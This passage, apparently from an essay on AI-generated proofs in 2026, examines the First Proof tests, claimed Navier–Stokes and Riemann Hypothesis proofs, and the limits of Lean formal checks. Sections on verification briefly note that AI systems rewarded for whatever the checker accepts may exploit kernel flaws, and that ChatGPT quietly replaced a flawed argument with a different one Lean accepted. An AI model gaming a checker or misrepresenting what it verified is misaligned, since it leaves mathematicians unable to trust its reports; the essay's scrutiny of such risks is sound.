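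As with the four-colour theorem, people devised the reduction and could explain it, and they needed computers mainly because there were too many steps. But computers also take some steps in such proofs that people could have taken. Hales and Ferguson used computers in the original proof only after doing as much as they could by hand, whereas in the revised version the team let computers take over many laborious arguments that people had already worked out.

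## The AI-generated proofs of 2026

Appel and Haken worked out the strategy for the four-colour proof themselves and used a computer to check cases. In 2026 AI systems began to supply strategies too, or at least parts of them, for some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Their contribution is easy to misjudge. Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that most of the public evidence suffers from reporting bias. People announce successes but not failures, and they often do not disclose how many attempts a success took, how much computing it needed or how much help people gave. So before concluding that machines have surpassed people, we have to ask what each proof establishes, what human work it started from and whether people could have found it without AI.

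### Ten problems with hidden answers

In the First Proof project, mathematicians keep their own solutions secret until AI systems have tried the problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collects ten problems that came up in mathematicians' own research. Each contributor already had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. The contributors first tried their problems on several ordinary models for up to thirty minutes. One problem dropped out because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a search with a language model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. The models solved none of the remaining ten.

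Abouzaid and colleagues then ran four systems themselves at the end of May. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Academic teams had built the other three, using programs that call publicly available models. Each system had twenty-four hours for all ten problems and no human help. They produced thirty-nine solutions, because a technical fault kept one system from answering one problem. Thirty specialists judged the solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and at least two specialists judged each solution.

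For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. For two more, the best solution might have been repairable with a lot of work. No system made much progress on the tenth, a problem in metric geometry. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The figure of seven combines the best attempts of four systems, so any one system may have solved fewer. The solutions varied in how much they relied on other people's work. On a problem about equations with random terms, one system found a correct argument that differed from the contributors' own and impressed the referees. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that its contributor had already published for a similar problem. Several solutions to this problem copied his phrases and even his labels without citing him. The referees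 often found that a solution covered the routine steps in great detail but skimmed over the hardest one, with only the claim that it followed from "standard arguments".

The test shows that these systems can prove things nobody has shown them how to prove. It cannot show that they go beyond people, because people had already solved every problem. Its results also apply only to problems with short proofs, since the rules excluded all others. A third batch, in October, allowed proofs of up to twelve pages. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the five systems tested on it solved nine, seven, four, three and none of the ten problems, but warns against pooling the two batches because the problems and the scoring had changed.

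### Points one unit apart

Testing whether machines can get further than people requires problems that nobody had solved. One is Erdős's unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with a well-chosen spacing does slightly better, and he conjectured that nothing does much better: for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01 or 1.0001, the number of pairs is smaller than n to that power once n is large enough. To refute the conjecture, someone has to find a single exponent above 1 and arbitrarily large sets of points in which the number of pairs is at least n to that power.

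OpenAI announced such a refutation in May 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI calls it the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. For the formal version, Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, steered ChatGPT through the translation into Lean and announced on 26 June that it was complete.

Gowers's remark that machines do well on paths that people think unpromising seems to fit the counterexample, since someone who believes a conjecture is unlikely to spend years trying to refute it. If that is why people missed the counterexample, they could have found it but had no good reason to look for it.

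### A fluid with a push

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A mathematician can settle it by proving that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, with no outside force acting on it, will always keep moving smoothly. She can also settle it by describing a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force that together make the equations break down.

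OpenAI's proof of 8 September takes the second way. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) describes the result as a singularity of the forced equations, in which the flow starts smoothly and its energy stays finite, but it breaks down in finite time. This is one of the answers the prize problem allows, but it leaves open whether a flow can break down without an external force.

Allowing a force makes the problem easier to approach, because one can choose any flow whose speed grows without limit and use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it. Usually that force also becomes infinite, which the rules forbid, so the hard part is designing a flow that breaks down while the force stays smooth.

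Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years on constructions of this kind with pencil and paper, using the Euler equations, which are simpler because they describe a fluid without viscosity. They succeeded with rough forces. Gamburd describes their method as repeating one gluing step infinitely many times. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Buckmaster, of New York University, then worked on the same programme for about a year with help from several language models. On 7 September they announced that they could make the Euler equations break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and said that no language model had proposed it.

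OpenAI made its announcement the next day. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the company's mathematicians had directed the 10,000 agents, which ran on a model that the public could not use. The agents worked 88 hours each, or 880,000 hours in total, about as many as 440 people work in a year. An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, but probably few mathematical problems have ever had 440 people working on them for a year. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* puts the reported cost at $15 million, at least ten thousand times the cost of a First Proof problem.

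*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress during the previous week and had then adopted the same method. Sebastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the company's. He said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to theirs. Bubeck dated that proof to the weekend before the announcement, and on Buckmaster's account OpenAI had heard of their progress by then. Buckmaster said that he had not seen the proof and did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

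A proof checker cannot resolve this. As *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* points out, a kernel certifies that a proof is correct, which leaves open whether two teams have found the same proof. (It is not even certain that OpenAI's 166 pages and its Lean code contain the same proof.)

Bubeck's and Buckmaster's accounts differ less about the machine's independence than the quarrel suggests. In both, the model had Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method to start from. Buckmaster's account adds that OpenAI had a hint that the method was worth pursuing. Such a hint can be valuable even if it contains no formulas, because most of the effort in a search goes into approaches that fail.

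It is harder to say whether people would have reached the result without machines. Córdoba said that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock", so he presumably did not think the last steps were close. Alpöge and Buckmaster may have been closer, and Understanding AI reports that they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, but they were using machines too. The evidence supports only the claim that people found the initial approach and machines completed the remaining steps faster than people were completing them.

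### What OpenAI proved about Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October OpenAI announced several more results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) lists three of them. One is a proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a question about how little area a needle needs to turn round. Another is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. A committee of five physicists initially withheld the proof, and the Lean code came out later.

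Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces inside atoms, but mathematicians have never been sure that its equations define anything. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists and that it has a *mass gap*, which means that any disturbance of empty space must have at least some fixed amount of energy above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence but not the mass gap, and described existence as part of the prize problem.

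The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit objects that this is not the kind of existence the problem asks for. The problem's official statement, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, says that existence by *compactness* does not count unless the prover also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Compactness guarantees, for example, that an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 keeps coming arbitrarily close to at least one number, but we may not know which, and there may be more than one. Similarly, one can prove that finer and finer approximations of a physical theory approach something without knowing whether it behaves as Yang–Mills theory should.

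According to Woit, OpenAI's proof is of this sort and establishes neither the mass gap nor anything comparable. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* describes the theories in OpenAI's announcement as interacting, which would be one fact about the limit. That would not answer Woit, since an interacting theory could still lack a mass gap. He seems to be right about the prize problem, because the text he cites explicitly excludes this case, though the theorem may still be important.

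His objection also means the result does not show that the machine did what mathematicians had failed to do for decades. They had failed at a harder task, and the official statement gave them little reason to attempt the easier one.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, which assigns a complex number to every complex number except 1. According to the hypothesis, the function's zeros, the points where its value is zero, all lie on the line of numbers with real part one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the usual estimate of the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x.

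People had used AI to work on the hypothesis in two ways before anyone claimed to have proved it. In August, Alpöge and Furman published a claimed proof, discovered by an unreleased version of Claude, that more than 67.25 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, which would still allow infinitely many exceptions. OpenAI, meanwhile, had found a *zero-free region* that excludes zeros with a real part above 7/8, which limits how far an exception could be from the line. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several formal proofs by other people that refine or use OpenAI's result.

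Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, in a letter that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He says that the argument descends from one that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem. Stepanov's argument shows that an equation has few solutions by constructing a polynomial of low degree that vanishes to a high order at every solution. This works because a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, and at most ten if it vanishes to the tenth order at each of them, meaning that its first nine derivatives are also zero there.

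Applying the same idea to the prime numbers would require something like a derivative of a whole number. Alpöge's substitute involves *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a long chain serves part of the purpose that the order of vanishing served for Stepanov. Alpöge says that he proposed combining two ideas from a much simpler problem and found the right setting for them, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Claude's suggestions included the length of the chain, which should be √X lifts to count primes up to X.

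HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Alpöge began in earnest on 6 October, made the decisive advance on 15 November and reached a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis the next day. He released the proof only as Lean code, which runs to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library said they had "full confidence" in the proof, in a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then several independent proof checkers had accepted it. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the general version covers an important family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not every function for which mathematicians expect a similar result.

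Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that no conventional paper had explained the argument by 26 November. The Clay Institute was still treating the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but this doesn't indicate doubt about the proof, since its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by ENTER.CO, considers the proof extremely likely to be correct but says that no human understands it yet.

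This is probably the best example so far of a machine combining more premises than one person can. Alpöge writes that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had once imagined it would need. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports his admission that he has only a limited mastery of some of it, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. Other people know that subject well, so the specialists of 2026 may have been rather like the storekeeper, the factory worker and the toxicologist, each of whom knew something the conclusion needed. The comparison is imperfect because, by Alpöge's account, someone had to invent the chain of lifts as well as combine what the specialists knew.

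Claude also worked with Alpöge. The mathematician Steven Strogatz thinks Alpöge played a central part in telling it which ideas to explore, and compares the two to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

### What seventeen million lines show

Someone who hears that a proof has seventeen million lines may conclude that no person could have found it. The table gives reading times for this and other formal proofs, again assuming ten seconds a line and 250 eight-hour days a year.

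| Formal proof | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 60,000 | 21 days |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | 616,000 | 214 days |
| Unit-distance disproof | 1.2 million | 1.7 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 14 million | 19 years |
| Riemann Hypothesis | 17.4 million | 24 years |

People proved Fermat's Last Theorem without AI. Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, published the final part of the proof in 1995 in about 130 pages, and many number theorists have studied it. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out to translate the proof into Lean. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude then completed the whole project in eleven days, producing some fourteen million lines.

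Most of those lines presumably spell out mathematics that Wiles could take for granted, and the same may be true of the Riemann proof. Some of the Riemann proof's length may also be waste. Alpöge told critics that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and he expects people to be able to simplify the argument a great deal. Business Standard reports that he was joking about the 250,000-page version mentioned in news reports.

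This file has so many lines that nobody is going to check it by reading it, but the argument may be no longer or harder than others that people have found. To find out, we would need to know how short the proof becomes once specialists have rewritten it for each other.

### A human draft of nine hundred pages

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil revealed that Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for almost twelve years. According to thezvi, the manuscript is 940 pages long. Masullo used no AI, partly because he feared it might take his ideas without crediting him. His approach is completely different from Alpöge's.

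Nobody yet knows whether the draft is correct. Brian Conrad of Stanford told reporters it was credible and had no major gaps, but he supervised Masullo's doctorate, and specialists will need a long time to check its 900 pages. Masullo says the paper isn't ready to submit. No proof checker has accepted any of it, so there is far better evidence for Alpöge's proof than for Masullo's.

If the draft is correct, or if Masullo can repair it, then one person could prove the Riemann Hypothesis without a machine's help, though perhaps not by the route Claude took. Claude's advantage would then be mostly speed, six weeks to Masullo's twelve years. That comparison somewhat overstates Claude's speed, because Claude had already learned from the work of generations of number theorists, though Masullo had their work to learn from too.

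If the draft fails, we learn much less. People would then have tried and failed for 167 years, but they had been trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years when Wiles succeeded. We can conclude from a long record of failure that a problem is hard, but not whether people would have solved it in the next decade. Now that a machine has produced a proof, we may never find out.

The Riemann proof is stronger evidence than the unit-distance counterexample that machines can reach results people would not have reached soon. People could have refuted the unit-distance conjecture by trying something they thought unlikely to work. They already had every incentive to try to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently speculated that even an AI-assisted proof might not come until 2050. None of the 2026 results shows that a machine has reached something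 people could never reach.

### Sarnak's test and Gowers's test

All these systems learned mathematics from people. Tao stresses how much they depend on the clear, general theories that mathematicians developed from their discoveries over centuries, because the systems were trained on those theories. Sarnak has proposed a test of what a machine could do without them. Gamburd reports that Sarnak calls it the AlphaZero Test, after the chess program that taught itself to play without studying human games. The machine would have "no access to any outside data or theory". It would receive a conjecture by the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, in Ramanujan's own terms, and have to say whether it is true.

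The conjecture is a good choice because it is easy to state and hard to prove. In 1916 Ramanujan studied a sequence of whole numbers that begins 1, −24, 252. He conjectured that for every prime p, the size of the number in position p is at most 2p^(11/2). For p = 2, the number is −24 and the limit is about 90. Anyone with a calculator can test more primes, but the conjecture covers infinitely many. Pierre Deligne proved it in 1974 using an elaborate geometric theory that other mathematicians had developed for quite different purposes.

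Sarnak predicts that the machine will fail, and that it will also fail with most theorems whose proofs rely on large theories. If it passed, we would know that machines do not need the theories people have built, and can either invent their own or do without any. If they can do without any, this would lead to the future Sarnak describes, in which people know theorems without understanding them.

A failure would show less, because the test measures independence from human mathematics. Deligne could not have passed it, and neither could Ramanujan, who could not prove his own conjecture. Hardly any mathematician gets far without premises that earlier people established. A machine that combines those premises in a way no person could has gone beyond people, even though it relies on their work.

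Gowers instead wants to see machines prove theorems by methods that are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". A machine would not meet this standard by merely trying more combinations than people can, or by translating a known proof into a new setting, as three systems did in First Proof. Meeting it would show that the machine had contributed an idea, and one that people can understand. A method can seem natural only to people who have understood it, so a proof that nobody can ever follow would not qualify, however impressive it is.

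The novel argument that impressed the referees in First Proof may be a small example of what Gowers has in mind, and the Riemann proof could become a much larger one. After describing Claude's suggestion that the chain should have √X lifts, Alpöge adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" People say this kind of thing about a surprising idea once it has come to seem natural to them. But he is describing one step in his own proof, and other mathematicians cannot say whether they agree until they have followed the rest.

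## What a formal check does and does not establish

A day after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the maintainers of Lean and of Mathlib, its mathematical library, certified that the proof was correct. Nobody can read its seventeen million lines of Lean in a day, but the maintainers could check the proof without following the argument or trusting Alpöge or Claude. They only had to trust a few fairly small programs and make sure that a short formal statement means the same as the Riemann Hypothesis. The programs have turned out to be very reliable. Most of the trouble with machine-written formal proofs comes from the statements and from the papers that accompany the code.

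### A proof in two lines

Here is a complete theorem with its proof, adapted from an example in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem and_flip {A B : Prop} : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names and states the theorem that, for any two statements A and B, if "A and B" is true, then so is "B and A". The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of an "if … then" statement as a recipe for turning any proof of the first part into a proof of the second. This recipe takes a proof h of "A and B" and combines its two halves in reverse order, first h.right, which proves B, and then h.left, which proves A.

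The kernel goes through the recipe and works out what it proves. Since h.right proves B and h.left proves A, the pair proves "B and A", which matches the first line. If someone had typed the halves in their original order, the pair would prove "A and B", and Lean would reject it. Checking a long proof involves a huge number of comparisons like this one.

A user can also replace the second line with the words "by grind", which make Lean run a program that searches for a proof. That program is far more complicated than the kernel and may well contain errors, but these do little harm because the kernel still has to check whatever the program finds as an explicit proof. If the search goes wrong, the user gets no proof, not a false theorem. The same is true when a language model does the search. Confidence in the result therefore depends on the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the computer,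 not on who or what found the proof.

### What the kernel can miss

The kernel may contain a mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean, like other software, has had bugs. A mathematician's honest mistake is unlikely to trigger one. But developers reward AI systems for whatever the checker accepts, so a long search might find a flaw that no person would stumble on. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, warn that machine proofs may exploit holes in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code written to deceive.

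Users can also add axioms, including false ones. Someone who adds the axiom that 0 = 1 can prove anything. A more common problem is "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof so that people can fill the gap later. The editor marks a theorem with two blue ticks even if it relies on an earlier theorem whose proof is missing. To find such gaps, users can have Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on. The list should contain at most three standard axioms, such as the one that lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection without saying how. Some proofs instead rely on the kernel accepting the output of a compiled program. This adds another axiom to the list, and according to The Lean Language Reference, outside checkers cannot check proofs that use it.

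A definition may not mean what its name suggests. If someone defines a prime as a whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself, but forgets to exclude 1, Lean will accept a proof that 2 is the sum of two primes. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a complicated statement TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, even though it is not the Riemann Hypothesis. Users can even redefine the whole numbers, so that a theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

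Even with the right definitions, the formal theorem may differ from the one people wanted. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A famous conjecture says that there are infinitely many such pairs, or in other words that for every number N there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. A hurried translator might write:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
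```

In words, for every N there is a p such that if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime. This is trivially true, though it sounds close to the intended statement. Whatever N is, we can choose p = 0, which is not greater than N, and logicians count an "if … then" statement as true when its first part is false. Lean would accept a one-line proof. The correct version differs by one symbol, with ∧ ("and") in place of → ("if … then").

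Finally, the kernel checks only the formal proof, so even when the formal theorem is exactly right, its proof may differ from the one in the accompanying paper.

### Translating mathematics into Lean

These mistakes have become more pressing because AI systems have made formal proofs much faster to produce. In 2005 the logicians Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that a person needed forty hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, supposes that a page of research takes twenty times as long. At that rate, formalising OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI took 17. The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, since many agents can work during the same hour. It is also valid only if the Lean code is a formalisation of the paper.

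*Autoformalisation* is an AI system's translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. *From Solvers to Research* describes it as a specification task, and "not merely a change of notation". Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that people use the word for two different tasks. In the first, they already have a correct formal statement and a proof in prose, and want any formal proof of that statement. In the second, they want a faithful translation of a whole text, including its definitions and arguments. A successful check in Lean is enough to show that the system has done the first task, but not the second.

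An example from Bastounis and colleagues shows how easily people could confuse the two. They wrote a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but the proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They then asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean. It produced a proof that Lean accepts, but which uses the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was right.

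Correct arguments can change too. ChatGPT was given a proof about symmetric matrices that begins with a change of coordinates, and it produced one that leaves the coordinates alone. Bastounis and colleagues explain that this should be expected, because the system revises its attempt until Lean accepts something and isn't rewarded for keeping to the original. If the original is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

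Translating the statements is also hard. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, tested a system for turning research into Lean on 143 problems from theoretical computer science. Nearly all of its formal statements compiled, meaning that Lean found them well formed, but only about 57 to 62 per cent were faithful to the originals. Compiling is therefore weak evidence that a translation is faithful, though stronger language models than the two this system used might do better.

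Meta ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. In spring 2026 it announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who reviewed parts of the result. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements. He said he could not find one without a fatal error. These comments cover individual books, so they do not give an error rate for all 26. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, but relied mainly on other AI systems.

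### Whether a program could always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could do this perfectly. They imagine a textbook that gives a whole-number equation for each n, and lets n be the smallest number for which the equation has no solution. The textbook then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. If there isn't, r is undefined, and a faithful translator should refuse to turn the statement into a theorem.

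To find out whether n exists, a program could try 0, then 1, then 2, and look for a solution to each equation. If an equation has no solution, the search for one never ends. No program can always tell in advance which searches will end, a limit known from Turing's *halting problem*. Even a device that solved the halting problem, and so could determine at once whether each equation has a solution, might not settle the question. If every equation has one, we would go on trying new values of n forever without learning that none of them works. Deciding whether r exists is therefore harder than the halting problem, and Bastounis and colleagues use results about whole-number equations to show that no program can do it in general. They add that resolving ambiguities in mathematical texts can be arbitrarily hard by the usual ranking of such problems.

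Lean does not catch this kind of mistake. In one of the examples, the equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so no n qualifies and r does not exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n = 0 and r = 1 without warning, and Lean accepts the algebra.

The theoretical result rules out a translator that is right about every possible text. It does not show how often a good translator would go wrong on the texts mathematicians actually write, whose authors usually prove that something exists before they use it. Human translators presumably cannot settle every question of existence either, and a translator does not always have to. It could add "assuming that n exists" to the translated theorem and draw the reader's attention to the addition. The translation would still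 not be faithful, because the author made no such assumption, but an assumption that readers can see is much less dangerous than one that Lean silently fills in. The evidence from Meta's textbooks seems a better reason to distrust current systems than the theoretical result does.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

OpenAI described its Navier–Stokes code as formalising "the results presented in" the accompanying paper. This is a weaker claim than saying that the code formalises the paper's arguments, but readers could easily assume that Lean had checked the paper itself. Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the paper and found places where they differ.

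One of these is an estimate that limits the size of one function in terms of another. According to the paper, to control the first m derivatives of the first function, it is enough to control the first m + 4 derivatives of the second. (The first derivative measures how fast a function changes, the second measures how fast that rate changes, and so on.) The closest theorem in the Lean code requires control of the first m + 5. The numbers differ because the two proofs add up different infinite series. The Lean theorem is weaker because it needs a stronger assumption to reach the same conclusion, so Lean has not verified the estimate in the paper.

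The other example is a bound on the effect of pressure, used in a step that shows two solutions to be the same. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two flows, while the Lean code's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The paper relies on a theorem from the literature. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact, presumably because it took less work to formalise. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own model, which passages worried them, it reported the same discrepancies.

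Neither example is a reason to doubt the final theorem. The kernel will accept the whole Lean proof if a weaker estimate is enough for the rest of it, and will reject it otherwise. The Hindustan Times reports that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code contains a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that community members ran the code through their own checkers and it passed. OpenAI replied, also in the Hindustan Times, that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

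If OpenAI is right, people have excellent evidence for the proof that Lean checked but not much for the one they can read. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper needs refereeing like any other, which seems right. They do not claim that it is wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the discrepancies, but they matter to a mathematician who uses the paper's estimate in her own work, because Lean has never checked that estimate.

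### How agents choose what to formalise

Such differences can arise even when agents are told to follow the prose. Chen and colleagues designed their system to follow it, but its agents still sometimes substituted a construction that made the next steps easier. In a simplified version of what happened, the original proof takes the larger of two numbers A and B, and the agent takes A + B + 1 instead. Both are at least as large as A and B, so either works, but the two proofs no longer match.

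In November, Gyevnár and DeDeo examined what agents do when nobody tells them where to work. They replayed the histories of nine large Lean projects, with more than 6,000 recorded changes. At each point, they showed the project in its state at that time to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 and asked each model to take the next step. They then compared the models' changes with the ones people had made.

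The agents mostly filled gaps. Of the definitions they modified (here including theorems and their proofs), between 59 and 92 per cent contained a "sorry", which marks a gap, compared with 19 per cent for people. People removed definitions at least eight times as often as any agent and worked more on the densely connected middle of a proof, where many later results depend on each definition. The agents tended to work near the axioms or the final theorem. A typical change by a person altered 20 characters of an existing definition, compared with 84 to 150 for the agents.

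This study measured where the agents worked, not whether their results were faithful. The instruction to take the next step was also vague, and Gyevnár and DeDeo grant that filling marked gaps is a reasonable reading of it. But people often delete a definition because they have realised it is wrong. Agents that hardly ever delete anything may be more likely to build on a bad definition, and no "sorry" marks a definition that is complete but wrong.

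### Several checkers and one theorem

The people who verified the Riemann proof had to make sure that it proved the right theorem. They had a considerable advantage because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, as part of their work on Mathlib. Nobody could therefore have adjusted the statement to make the proof succeed.

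IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities explaining how they checked the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers put that version in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained identical copies of the raw proof. They then ran the checkers on the raw proof, which contains no executable code, so any malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not have interfered.

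Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. unwire.hk reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to HeadTopics, a checker called nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, although five hit a limit on computing steps and Sutherland had to rerun them with a higher one. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* adds that some full checks were still running when he updated the log on 22 November.

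Different people wrote these checkers in different programming languages and ran them on many machines, so the proof is very unlikely to have passed because of a programming error or a hardware fault.

But all the checkers apply the same logic, so if that logic were inconsistent, they could all be wrong together. The joint statement responds that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory. People must still trust some checker to verify those proofs. As for the axioms, mathematicians already rely on them for almost all other mathematics, so an error there would undermine far more than the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

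The checkers would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Understanding AI's claim that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs omits this possibility. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function incorrectly, more checkers would not have caught the mistake. People had to read the definitions to rule this out. Sutherland also tried using the theorem to prove another statement equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good test because the two would probably not have been equivalent under a mistaken definition. Alpöge released only code, so there was no paper that could differ from it. The formal check will not cover any paper that people write about the proof later.

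### A procedure for validating a machine proof

De Moura says that when someone writes to Terence Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, Tao tells them to check it in Lean first. A sensible check of a proof that nobody has followed would follow these steps in order.

1. A specialist writes down in ordinary words what the theorem is supposed to say, including any condition that makes it easier than the famous problem. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, this means mentioning the outside force. The dispute over Yang–Mills theory belongs here, and Lean code cannot settle it. This step needs a person.

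2. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject puts the formal statement in a separate file and reads every definition that it depends on. Members of the Lean community recommend that such files use nothing outside Mathlib, whose definitions many people have already examined. AI systems can help by looking for trivial proofs, such as p = 0 in the twin prime example, but a person has to decide whether the statement is right. It is best to do this before the search for a proof begins, as Chen and colleagues do, though their system leaves the review to an AI agent.

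3. A program compiles the proof on an isolated machine and exports it in a form that cannot run as code.

4. A program lists the axioms. A person needs to look only if the list contains anything besides the three standard ones.

5. A program compares the theorem in the exported proof with the statement from step 2. The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator for this, which also carries out step 3.

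6. The official kernel and at least one checker that other people wrote independently go through the exported proof, preferably on different machines.

7. If there is a paper and anyone intends to rely on its arguments, specialists referee it. They should not treat the formal proof as evidence for a particular lemma unless they have found that lemma in the code. An AI system can point out discrepancies, as GPT-6 Astra did, but a person has to judge whether they matter. Checkers went through the Riemann proof in minutes, whereas refereeing a paper about it could take years.

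## Whether people can come to understand a machine's proof afterwards

After a checker accepts a proof, mathematicians can take as long as they like to find out why the theorem is true. If they usually succeed, the two main views about machine conclusions differ only over when people know the theorem. On one view, they know it as soon as the checker accepts the proof, and on the other, they know it once somebody understands why it is true, perhaps a year later. But if an important theorem stays unexplained however hard people try, the two views disagree about what knowledge is, because the second implies that nobody ever knows the theorem, even though every checker accepts the proof.

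### Tao's five stages

Tao describes five stages between an open problem and a settled piece of mathematics. People generate a proof, verify it, and write it up so that others can follow it. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and eventually it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. Tao says only the first stage was ever an explicit goal. This did little harm while people found the proofs, because whoever found a proof could usually explain it.

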